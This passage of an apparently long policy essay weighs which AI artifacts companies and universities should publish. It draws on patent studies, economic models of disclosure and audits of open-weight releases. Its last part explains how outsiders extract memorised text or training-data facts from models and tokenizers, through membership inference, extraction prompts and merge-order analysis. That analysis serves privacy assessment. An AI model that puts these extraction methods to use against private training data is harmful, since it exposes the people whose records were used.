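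Williams wrote both this study and the one on Celera, so a difference in outlook between researchers can't explain the different findings. But this study's result is an average, so it doesn't rule out serious harm from a few patents. A patent that its owner never enforces counts as much in the average as one whose owner threatens every laboratory in the field.

Surveys of academic biomedical researchers by Walsh, Cohen and Cho help explain why patents might have so little effect. Scientists reported that trouble getting materials from other laboratories held up their work more than patents did. Many academics appear not to know which patents they may be infringing, or not to worry about it. The surveys miss scientists who avoided heavily patented areas from the beginning, since they have no delay to report. But the results agree with those of Sampat and Williams, who used a completely different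 method.

### Why the results differ

The table sorts the cases by whether scientists needed the owner's cooperation. The percentages measure different outcomes, so they can't be ranked precisely.

| Case | What the owner controlled | Could others proceed without the owner? | Follow-on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents granted after publication | A legal right | Often, at some legal risk | 9 to 17 percent fewer citations |
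| Gene patents | A legal right | Often, at some legal risk | No important average effect |
| DuPont's mice | Patents and the terms of supply | Rarely for Cre-lox; more easily for Onco | 30 percent more citations after the agreements |
| Celera's genes | A dataset | Only by waiting or sequencing the gene again | 20 to 30 percent less |
| Biological resource centres | Stored samples | Only by obtaining or making the material elsewhere | More citations after deposit |

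Restriction seems to do the most damage when the owner controls something that researchers must physically have, such as a mouse or a dataset, because the owner can refuse to hand it over or attach conditions. A patent, by contrast, publicly discloses the invention, and scientists can often go ahead and use it.

Comparing the two types of mice helps test whether delivery is what matters, since DuPont was the restrictive owner in both cases. Onco mice had circulated informally before the agreements, while Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, so the Cre-lox agreement should have had the larger effect if delivery is what matters. Citations rose more for Cre-lox mice (47 percent) than for Onco mice (27 percent). This is only supporting evidence, because there were just 28 Cre-lox mice.

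Murray and Stern's result fits less well. Anyone could still read the articles after the patent grant, yet citations fell. Owners may have become stricter about sharing the associated materials once they held a patent, but then citations should have fallen more for patents on research tools than for other patents, and Murray and Stern found no sign that they did. Their estimate may reflect a real but smaller deterrent, or the early popularity of the patented articles wearing off.

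All of these estimates concern people who build on something that already exists. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017) separates the effect on follow-on research from the questions of how disclosure affects research and how stronger protection affects investment in new technologies. A company's lawyer can fairly object that a 20 percent loss in follow-on research does not show what the company would have spent without protection.

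### From mice to model weights

An architecture is mostly an idea, and a competent engineer can learn it from a good paper. Reading about weights, datasets and checkpoints is no substitute for having them. Code is in between. Outsiders can rewrite it from a description, as the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero did, but that took them thousands of hours.

The comparison with research materials has limits. A company can copy a file of weights for almost nothing, while breeding and shipping a mouse costs money. But mistakes in sharing weights are harder to undo, because the company can't recall the copies. Substitutes also matter more in AI. A laboratory studying how language models handle long documents can pick another open model, but one checking a published claim about a particular company's model needs that model.

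So we can't assume that keeping a model closed reduces follow-on research by 20 to 30 percent. The loss could be close to zero for work on language models in general, but close to total for work about that particular model or its private data. Celera at least sold access, while many companies won't sell their weights at any price.

For a small network that trains in an afternoon on one machine, the paper, architecture and code that PBOS releases give outsiders with suitable data most of what they need. They give much less for a large language model, because the computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Someone with only the recipe for the smaller Apertus model would have to repeat a run on about 15 trillion tokens, while someone with the weights could tune them on 10 million tokens, using about 1.5 million times less computing.

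This affects who does the follow-on research as well as how much gets done. Newcomers produced most of the gain from the mouse agreements. When outsiders have to train a large model before they can start, newcomers are the first to drop out, and companies and a few well-funded laboratories are best placed to use the released code. An academic who wins the right to publish a frontier model's training code may mainly help the sponsor's competitors, which is also why the sponsor will resist.

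Even if a developer releases a model's weights, researchers still need enough computing power to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one such processor. For most academics, a small model made with the same methods would be more useful than the frontier model itself, and it would probably cost the developer less to give away. A university negotiating with a frontier company should consider asking for such a model.

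### What researchers do with open weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), directly examines how scientists use AI models. The researchers selected eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, and for each family reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the models in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 (242 after removing duplicates) used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, the researchers examined 137 papers that used closed models.

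They sorted the uses into eight types:

| Use | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on new data | Yes |
| Compressing a model so that it runs more cheaply | Yes |
| Combining models | Yes |
| Modifying a model | Yes |
| Measuring how models run on particular hardware | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | Mostly |
| Examining a model's internal workings | Mostly |
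| Prompting (sending inputs and studying the outputs) | No |

Researchers did almost nothing with closed models except prompt them. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API, but they limit what customers can change and see. Miller and colleagues also note that developers withdraw old versions of closed models, so nobody can repeat experiments done on them.

These findings fit the comparison with research materials, but they don't measure the effect of releasing weights. The study selected papers that named open models and needed the weights, so it shows what kinds of research open weights make possible, but not how much research would disappear without them. Some of the teams might have answered a similar question by prompting. A stronger test would compare citations before and after a model's weights became public, some time after its paper, with those of a similar model that stayed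 closed.

These open-weight releases, which often leave out the training code, are almost the reverse of PBOS. Researchers found seven kinds of work to do with the weights that would be very hard or impossible without them. Judged by the range of research they make possible, the weights are one of the most useful artifacts, and PBOS withholds them, though there is good reason to do so when they contain private records.

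Nearly 90 percent of the papers had at least one academic author, about half had a company author, and about 35 percent had both. The academic share is high partly because academics publish more. The models were small, mostly between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so a single processor or a small cluster could usually run them.

The parties can recover some of the lost research without a public release. The PBOS research licence lets the project's own academics evaluate the trained model, but evaluation might mean only prompting. The licence should specify whether they and their students may also fine-tune the model and examine its internals. The parties could go further, as the DuPont agreements suggest, and offer the same short licence to any non-profit laboratory, with commercial rights reserved. If the weights might reveal private records, the company could let those laboratories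 work on its own machines, where they could still check a published finding.

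## Predicting what a company will agree to release

One company may publish its training code but not its weights, while another does the opposite. A university that can predict what a company will agree to release will know what to ask for. Economists have developed several theories of what companies disclose, mostly with drug and biotechnology firms in mind. Together, these theories explain much of what AI developers disclose.

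### Rewards for being first

Partha Dasgupta and Paul David traced the difference between science and technology to what people gain by disclosing a discovery. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* distinguishes scientists from technologists by their greater hurry to disclose what they find, rather than by the usual criteria, such as how abstract the knowledge is or who pays for it.

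*The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (David, 2003) explains why academics hurry to publish. A university can check that researchers turn up at the laboratory, but it can't easily measure the effort behind an idea, so it rewards results. A second paper reporting the same result adds little, so most of the credit goes to whoever published first. Academics therefore have to disclose a finding to benefit from it, whereas a company usually benefits by restricting access to it.

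The same result can therefore be science at a university and a trade secret at a company. Suppose a team finds a mix of training data that gives the same performance for 20 percent less computing. An academic would want to publish it before anyone else does. A company that spends $500 million a year on training could save $100 million with it, and wouldn't want its rivals to save the same share. PBOS would count this method as science if it contained no private data, but a method can be worth a lot to a company without containing any.

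Even a short announcement can help competitors. David points out that knowing something can be done is an important step towards discovering how. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length did much better at mathematics, but gave few details of the training. The following January, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model, R1. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but a company in the lead has reason to worry about revealing a paper's headline result as well as its methods.

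According to David, academics also withhold raw data and neglect the documentation that would make it useful to others, because they are racing to be first. A company that wants usable code from its academic partners should set a deadline and a documentation standard in the contract, even if both sides agree that the code will be open.

### Why research moves from universities to firms

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models when a line of research should move from a university to a firm. The model assumes that a firm can buy exclusive rights to an idea at any stage. This removes the traditional argument for university research, which is that firms underinvest because others can copy their results. Universities still have a role in the model because scientists will accept lower pay if they can choose what to work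 on.

In the model, an idea becomes a product worth *V* if it succeeds at each of *k* successive stages. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative strategy, which never advances the project. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability *α*, but nobody knows the preference until the scientist has seen the idea.

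University scientists do what they prefer. A firm makes its scientists follow the practical strategy, whether they like it or not. Scientists could earn *R* in another profession, and having to follow the strategy they like less costs them *z*. The university wage is therefore *w*ₐ = *R*, and the firm has to pay *w*ₚ = *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. With one scientist at the last stage, the expected payoffs are:

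- in a firm, *pV* − *w*ₚ
- in a university, *αpV* − *w*ₐ

The firm does better when *pV* is greater than *z*. For an earlier stage *i*, the same formulas apply with *V* replaced by Πᵢ₊₁, the value of reaching the next stage. This value is smaller at earlier stages because more can still go wrong and there are more wages left to pay. If a university is the better choice at one stage, it is also the better choice at every earlier stage.

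Take a project with three stages, where *V* is 16, *p* and *α* are both 0.5, *R* is 0.2 and *z* is 2. The university wage is 0.2 and the firm's wage is 1.2. Working backwards from the last stage gives:

| Stage | Payoff in a firm | Payoff in a university | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 × 16 − 1.2 = 6.8 | 0.25 × 16 − 0.2 = 3.8 | Firm |
| 2 | 0.5 × 6.8 − 1.2 = 2.2 | 0.25 × 6.8 − 0.2 = 1.5 | Firm |
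| 1 | 0.5 × 2.2 − 1.2 = −0.1 | 0.25 × 2.2 − 0.2 = 0.35 | University |

A firm that owned the idea from the start would expect to lose money and drop it. A university that kept the project to the end would also lose slightly, about 0.01, because its scientists would work on something else too often. The project is worth doing only if a university starts it and a firm finishes it.

Aghion and colleagues also show that a firm taking over too early can make a project less likely to succeed. In their example, a project has eight stages and can employ several scientists at each. It does best if a university handles the first three stages, which gives a 7.8 percent chance of a finished product. If a firm buys the idea as soon as it can make any profit, the university handles only the first stage and the chance falls to 4.4 percent. The firm hires fewer scientists for the early work because it has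 to pay each one more. But the example exaggerates the difference by setting the university wage at zero, which lets a university afford unlimited scientists.

The result depends on scientists accepting lower pay for freedom. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which suggests they accept roughly 20 to 30 percent less. That is a large saving when salaries are the main cost, as they are in the model, but it doesn't reduce the cost of computing. If the first stage in the table also required 0.4 worth of computing, the university would still do better than the firm, but its payoff would fall to −0.05 and neither would start the research. Some early research may therefore be possible only at a frontier developer that already has the machines.

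In this model, the line depends on how far a result is from earning money. For the marketplace in the PBOS negotiation, an architecture is several steps away from a negotiating agent that customers would use, while the trained agent is nearly the finished product, so the PBOS line is close to the model's. But a frontier developer can use a better data mix directly in its next training run. Under the model, the data mix therefore belongs with the firm, although it would count as science under the PBOS line.

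### How much a licence depends on the inventor

Most inventions that universities license are far from being products. *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (Jensen and Thursby, 2001) reports a survey of technology transfer offices at 62 American research universities, covering 1991 to 1995. When licensed, 48 percent of the inventions were only a proof of concept, another 29 percent had only a laboratory prototype, and 12 percent were ready for practical or commercial use. The offices said 71 percent could succeed commercially only if the inventor kept working with the company.

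Jensen and Thursby conclude that an inventor who has already received a lump sum has no financial reason to do more work. A research grant from the company doesn't solve this by itself, but royalties or shares do, because the inventor earns more if the product sells.

Academics who release their code would have less reason to help the company turn it into a product, which complicates the argument by Bergemann and colleagues that these academics won't become competitors. A company that needs this help should make payment for it depend on the outcome.

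Giving code away will usually cost the university little. At the universities surveyed, the five most lucrative inventions brought in an average of 78 percent of each university's licence income, and only 22 percent of licences had more than one bidder. An office that holds back every repository in the hope of selling it will find no buyer for most of them.

Most of the few inventions in the survey that were ready for use were software or laboratory reagents. A company that licenses a half-finished drug has some protection because rivals would need the inventor too. An AI developer has much less protection with a working, well-documented repository, since a capable engineer elsewhere can run it without speaking to the people who wrote it.

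### Bargaining over publication

Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, modelled a scientist and a firm who negotiate pay and publication together. The scientist values each unit of disclosure, *d*, at *b*. The firm earns Π if it has the market to itself and a smaller amount, π, if a competitor enters. The chance of entry is *F*(*i*, *d*), where *i* is 1 if the firm takes out a patent and 0 if it doesn't. More publication makes entry more likely. Provided the scientist's wage stays above zero, the two sides choose the terms that maximise their combined gain, where *k* is now the cost of the research:

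*bd* + Π − *k* − *F*(*i*, *d*)(Π − π)

The firm and the scientist agree to disclose more as long as the scientist gains more from it than the firm expects to lose. Suppose the firm's profit is 100 without a competitor (Π) and 40 with one (π), and publishing everything is worth 3 to the scientist but raises the chance of entry by 20 percentage points. The firm's expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so they keep the work secret. If a patent blocked four-fifths of that additional entry, and applying for it revealed nothing new, the expected loss would fall to 2.4. They would then publish, and the scientist would accept a lower wage in return.

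In this model, stronger patents can therefore lead to more publication. This fits the pharmaceutical industry, which combines strong patents with a lot of published research. Gans and colleagues also cite Human Genome Sciences, which published 52 papers in 1999 but fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004, after the US patent office had tightened its requirements for gene patents. That example is less convincing because the company's patent filings rose over the same period, which is odd if patents had become less useful to it. It may also have had other reasons to publish less.

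The basic model describes a firm and its own employee. A university can't always make the same trade, because it may refuse to give up publication at any price. But the model shows why allowing publication can cost a company too much. If publishing a training method raised the chance of losing a $1 billion advantage by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $10 million, and few academic teams could offer a discount that large.

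Patents also protect training methods poorly, because a rival can use a method inside its own data centre, where the patent's owner will struggle to detect it. But other barriers can protect a method as a patent would. If readers can't use a paper without transcripts that only one company has, publishing it barely raises the chance of competition.

### Giving away what makes the rest more valuable

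Economists use the term "selective revealing" for a company's choice to publish some of what it knows and protect the rest. A company can benefit from publishing something if outsiders then improve it or it becomes a standard, as long as the company still controls something that others need.

In *The Rise of Corporate Science in AI* (2020), Hartmann and Henkel apply similar reasoning to companies that publish AI methods but keep their data private. Better methods make data more useful, so the company with the data gains most from them, whoever invents them. Hartmann proposes in a thesis that this partly explains why companies did more AI research while corporate science in general was declining.

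These theories all predict that a company will give away what raises the value of the scarce asset it keeps. The marketplace's scarce asset is its transcripts. Better negotiation algorithms make them more valuable, so the marketplace should be willing to have the algorithms published. A frontier developer that trains largely on web text has no such dataset. Its scarce assets may instead be its best model and the knowledge of how to train the next one.

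The prediction is consistent with companies sometimes sharing data. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* presents a model in which a specialist firm willingly shares its market data with a large technology company that has entered its market. In that model, data from one market can improve products in another, so sharing changes how the two firms compete. A university therefore has reason to ask for a dataset before assuming it is off limits.

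There is a risk of circular reasoning here. If we look at what a company kept and then declare that this must have been the scarce thing, the prediction can never fail. A fairer test starts from what the company sells:

| Main source of income | What it should release | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace with private records | Architectures, training code | Records, and models trained on them |
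| Access to its own frontier model | Evaluation code, older or smaller models | Its best weights and its training methods |
| Chips, cloud computing or advertising | Weights, and perhaps the recipe | Whatever brings in its customers |
| Public or charitable funding | Everything it lawfully can | Restricted data |

### What developers release

The best recent record is *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026), an audit of 41 entries from 17 model families. Each entry is a release or a group of variants documented together. Islam and Zaman checked each entry against 24 yes-or-no requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The requirements concern pretraining and cover the origin and processing of the data, the computing and the methods. An AI model made a first pass, and both researchers then checked every entry.

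All 41 entries have public weights. The developers of 27 gave limited access to what went into the training, and these entries scored an average of 5.2 out of 24. The other 14 are fully open or close to it, and averaged 16.1. All 14 met the requirement on access to training code and gave enough information for others to replicate the data, while none of the 27 did either. Part of this gap results from the sorting method, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to divide the entries into the two groups. Even so, about two-thirds of the sample came with trained weights but without the code that produced them.

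That is close to the reverse of PBOS:

| Artifact | PBOS | Typical open-weight release | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Release | Release | Release |
| Training code | Release | Keep | Release |
| Training data | Keep, if private | Keep | Release |
| Trained weights | Keep, if trained on private data | Release | Release |

Only the architecture is treated the same in every column. Anyone who publishes weights also has to reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the model without it.

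The audit can't show how common each approach is among all developers. Islam and Zaman chose models with public weights and, with two exceptions, a technical report, so companies that release neither are missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, includes developers of closed models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and computing. The index had new questions and companies in 2025, so growing secrecy accounts for only part of the drop.

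Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the one before it in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7.

| Family | Kind of release | Scores from oldest to newest, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Llama (Meta) | Open-weight | 10, 6, 8 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | Open-weight | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
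| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Fully open | 15, 17, 17 |
| Apertus 1.0 | Fully open | 15 |

A developer's score can fall even if the developer hasn't become more secretive. If a new report leaves out a fact that was in the previous one, and doesn't say that nothing has changed, the new model loses the point. DeepSeek's reports also explain its architectures in detail, but most of the 24 requirements give no credit for this.

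**Developers that sell access.** OpenAI's gpt-oss models fit the prediction well. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of both models under a permissive licence, together with a tokenizer and code to run them, but kept private the training data and training code used to make them. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and did not release its weights.

DeepSeek is a harder case because it sells access to models whose weights anyone can download. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gave only temporary protection and that the company's value was in its team. If that is right, know-how is scarce, and releasing weights helps the company recruit more people who have it. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any release.

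**Some developers have other products to sell.** Alibaba has a large cloud business, and free Qwen models give customers a reason to rent its computers. Nvidia, which sells processors, has gone further by publishing weights, recipes and much of the training data for its Nemotron models. Both companies gain when more people train and run models, and they have less to lose if somebody copies their methods.

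Meta followed the same pattern for a while. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta could afford to release Llama because its business wasn't selling access to models. But in April 2026 Meta launched a model called Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Advertising was still Meta's main source of income, so a prediction based only on what the company sells would have been wrong. Training costs had risen, and Zuckerberg had written in 2025 that safety concerns would make Meta more careful about what it released. A university relying on a company's open releases should get access in writing, since the policy can change during a project.

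**Developers with public or charitable funding.** The developers of OLMo and Apertus have no model business to protect, and they release far more. Xu and colleagues do impose a small restriction, requiring people to accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the final Apertus 1.5 models. Fully open developers also leave gaps in their reporting. None of the 14 entries in the audit met the requirement on reporting the languages in the data, and OLMo 3 lost credit on its reporting of how much computing the final training run used.

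The fully open projects can publish their data partly because they chose data they were allowed to publish. Other developers may keep their data secret as much because of copyright as because of competition. The first Llama report listed its data sources and their proportions, including a collection of books, and authors sued Meta in 2023. Islam and Zaman found no equivalent list in the later Llama reports. Fear of lawsuits is a much weaker explanation for withholding training code, which seldom contains anyone else's work. Withholding code is therefore better evidence that developers think their methods are worth protecting.

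### How companies treat methods internally

Bergemann and colleagues see a norm inside companies of publishing the science and keeping the trained model private. That norm seems to be weakening at the frontier. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers had to convince more colleagues before they could publish. The account came from current and former staff, and DeepMind continued to publish much other work.

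Six months is longer than the roughly four months a sponsor could delay a paper under PBOS, so an academic partner of such a company might be asking for better terms than the company's own employees get.

A contract between two companies gives another view of what they consider valuable. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property. They divided it into two main groups:

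- **Models and products.** Microsoft's rights would last until 2032.
- **Research,** meaning the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The research category included models meant only for internal use. It excluded architectures, weights, finetuning code and the code that runs a model, so Microsoft's rights to those would not end early along with its rights to research.

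PBOS separates the architecture and training methods from the trained weights. Microsoft and OpenAI instead grouped the architecture with the weights of released models and treated the methods separately. The earlier end date for the methods looks more like a term OpenAI wanted in order to protect them than a sign that both companies expected them to go out of date quickly. This is because the clause about AGI would end Microsoft's access to the methods just when they had proved most powerful.

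This was a licence between partners, and neither company agreed to publish anything. Still, it shows that experienced negotiators can separate a confidential training method from an architecture. A university and a company could make the same distinction, which is lost when both are called "science".

### Whether the science alone gives an advantage

Bergemann and colleagues claim that "the science alone confers no competitive advantage". The best argument for this is that a method is useless without the means to apply it. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, argue that data and computing have become more decisive assets than talented people or new architectures alone. The release record gives some support, since open-weight developers reveal their architectures with every model and still invest in new ones. They therefore can't depend much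 on keeping the designs secret.

The best counterargument is that some readers already have the means to use what a company publishes. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it for the first GPT model the following year and later became one of Google's main competitors. Developers also now withhold code and delay their researchers' papers, which they would have little reason to do if they thought their training methods had no competitive value.

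These arguments are about different competitors. A published method doesn't help a company much if it lacks the data to train a competitive model, but the method may be the only thing missing if the company already has the data and computing power. The claim by Bergemann and colleagues is therefore reasonable for the marketplace, whose rivals don't have its transcripts. It is wrong as a general statement about frontier developers, because their closest rivals can often use a new method within months.

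The claim also holds better for some methods than for others. An architecture becomes public as soon as anyone releases the weights, so a developer that plans an open-weight release loses little by letting academics describe it first. Releasing the weights doesn't expose the data mix, the training schedule or the records of failed trials in the same way. A rival can run and tune the model with the weights, but can't tell directly from them which experiments the developer abandoned.

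Before drafting a list of open results, a university could ask the company which kinds of results its own researchers can publish, and after how long. If the company's staff can publish evaluation methods but not data mixes, academics will probably face the same limits. The university can then decide whether to ask for better terms or design the project around questions whose answers the company has no reason to keep secret.

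## Finding where the line falls in a real training pipeline

PBOS depends on the technical claims that trained weights carry information about the data used to train them and that untrained artifacts carry none. If the first claim is wrong, companies are keeping models secret for no good reason. If the second is wrong, a university could publish private information while following the contract exactly.

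### What outsiders can learn from weights

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a document tries to work out whether a model trained on it. Models usually assign a slightly higher probability to text they have trained on, but they also assign a high probability to any text that is easy to predict. A good test therefore compares the model with a reference model that never saw the document. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

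In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model had made a single pass over a normal amount of data. Repetition helped the attacker. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

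Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment on the fully open OLMo 2 1B. They repeated its mid-training and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The Allen Institute for AI's original model was a nearly perfect reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions. For new documents that the model saw once, the membership test had an AUC of 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones.

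The test is too weak to identify individual documents. If an auditor screened 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

Evidence of training is much stronger for a collection than for a single transcript. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, or 87 pairs when their only reference was an earlier published checkpoint. So one seller probably couldn't prove that the marketplace's model had trained on a particular negotiation, but someone with a hundred transcripts and a hundred comparable unseen ones might show that it had trained on the set.

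Marketplace messages may be easier to detect than most text. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, they caught 52 percent of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5 percent of full scientific papers. Marketplace messages are short and formulaic, so they resemble the posts more than the papers.

Banaei and colleagues also found that training a model on some scientific papers raised its probabilities for other papers it had not been trained on. This increase was larger than the additional increase from training on a particular paper. An auditor who has no comparable transcripts from outside the training data could therefore wrongly accuse a team of using the company's data when the team had used only similar public text.

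Extraction is more serious because it recovers the text itself. In the standard test, researchers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Given only the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, it reproduced nearly the whole book. A private transcript that appears once in the training data is probably much safer than a famous novel, which is copied and quoted all over the web.

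The measured extraction rate depends heavily on the test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B reproduced 7.24 percent of the tested passages from *The Great Gatsby* when it always chose the most likely next token. The figure was 20.91 percent when the researchers counted every passage the model had a sufficient chance of producing. A contract that sets a maximum extraction rate therefore has to specify the test.

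Keeping the weights on company servers doesn't stop people from extracting training text if the public can use the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2025 that recovered 76.8 percent of the same Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3 with plain requests to continue the text. Most of the paper's experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

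Models can also leak post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models readily reproduce examples from finetuning and reinforcement learning, and that string matching would have undercounted the leaked data by at least a factor of ten. A base model trained on the recovered examples achieved a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A company that pays experts to write example negotiations could lose much of that investment by releasing the weights of a model trained on them.

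Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a model that passes one kind of test may still fail the other. The first half of the PBOS claim is right, but leakage varies enormously, and PBOS treats a model trained once on a single transcript the same as one trained ten times on every transcript.

### What deduplication and differential privacy change

Removing duplicates takes little effort and reduces leakage. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times and found that the effect on the model grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At the threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen papers, the test detected 6 percent of papers inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent at four copies and 79 percent at eight. These rates are approximate because there were only about 100 pairs for each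 number of copies above one. Sellers often paste the same message into many conversations, so a marketplace would need to remove repeated messages as well as repeated conversations.

Later training also weakens the traces of a document. By the end of mid-training, documents inserted early in it had kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect. An open project may therefore reveal more by publishing its intermediate checkpoints than by publishing only the final model. But post-training removed little of what was left. After the full official recipe, 89 percent of the average effect remained, so a company can't make a model safe to release just by finishing its training on public data.

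Differential privacy guarantees mathematically that no single training example can influence the model beyond a set limit. The training program caps how much each example can contribute to an update and adds random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit on the influence that remains. When ε is 2, including an example can multiply the probability of any particular training outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for failure.

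In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter Google model with this guarantee. They tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. But the private model scored only 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.75 for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found the private model less accurate when writing about subjects from Wikipedia, with a factual score of 22.0 against 26.6 to 29.3 for ordinary Gemma models.

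The guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences separately. If a seller's conversations filled 200 sequences, the guarantee for all of them would weaken to an ε of 400, which is practically no protection. A marketplace would need to treat everything from one seller as a single example, which would probably require more noise or more data.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide patterns that many records share. A privately trained negotiator could still learn that bicycle sellers usually accept 15 percent below the asking price, and that may be what the company most wants to keep from competitors. If the company is concerned only about its customers' privacy, the contract could allow the release of privately trained weights, which PBOS would keep closed.

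### Tokenizers

Many developers publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. The finished tokenizer lists these merges in order.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed that this order gives away the proportions of different kinds of text in the sample. Each merge must have been the most common pair at its turn, which rules out some mixtures. Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English prose and Python code, and an outsider counts three pairs in samples of each. The counts here are invented:

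| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 2 | 34 |
| "t" and "h" | 24 | 8 |
| "s" and "e" | 9 | 20 |

Let *a* be the share of Python. If the tokenizer's first merge was the two spaces, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture as "t" and "h":

2(1 − *a*) + 34*a* ≥ 24(1 − *a*) + 8*a*

So *a* is at least 22/48, or 46 percent. If the next merge was "t" and "h", that pair must have been at least as common as "s" and "e":

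24(1 − *a*) + 8*a* ≥ 9(1 − *a*) + 20*a*

So *a* is at most 15/27, or 56 percent. Two merges are enough to put the share of Python between 46 and 56 percent, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of them. Because of sampling errors, no mixture satisfies every condition exactly, so Hayase and colleagues look for the one that comes closest. They estimated that 63 percent of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39 percent of the text used to train GPT-4o's was not in English.

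Outsiders can also examine a model's tokenizer to test whether its developer used a particular dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.771 for such a test on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and the test worked better on larger vocabularies.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, trace this leak to rare tokens. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to enter the vocabulary. A marketplace abbreviation that appears 400 times in public text and 700 times in the transcripts gets in only if the developer used the transcripts. A common word gets in either way, so its presence isn't evidence that the developer used them. Developers can shuffle the merge order or remove rare tokens, but at the vocabulary sizes that commercial models use, the attack still did better than guessing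 against every defence Jain and colleagues tested.

Building the vocabulary from public text avoids the leak, but the model will then split marketplace slang into more pieces. Even careful teams can overlook the problem. VaultGemma, for example, uses an ordinary tokenizer that the privacy guarantee does not cover.

### Settings, fitted curves, benchmarks and logs

**Data-mixing settings** can show what data a company has. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) publish theirs for a 3-billion-parameter model in *daVinci-LLM*, including the size of each source and the share of each category at every stage. They can do this because they also release their data. A marketplace's settings file might list 40 billion tokens of German payment disputes and have the program read them three times. The file is not trained, so PBOS would release it with the code. But competitors could use it to learn how many disputes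 the company has and which data improves the model. The university could publish the code with placeholder names and numbers.

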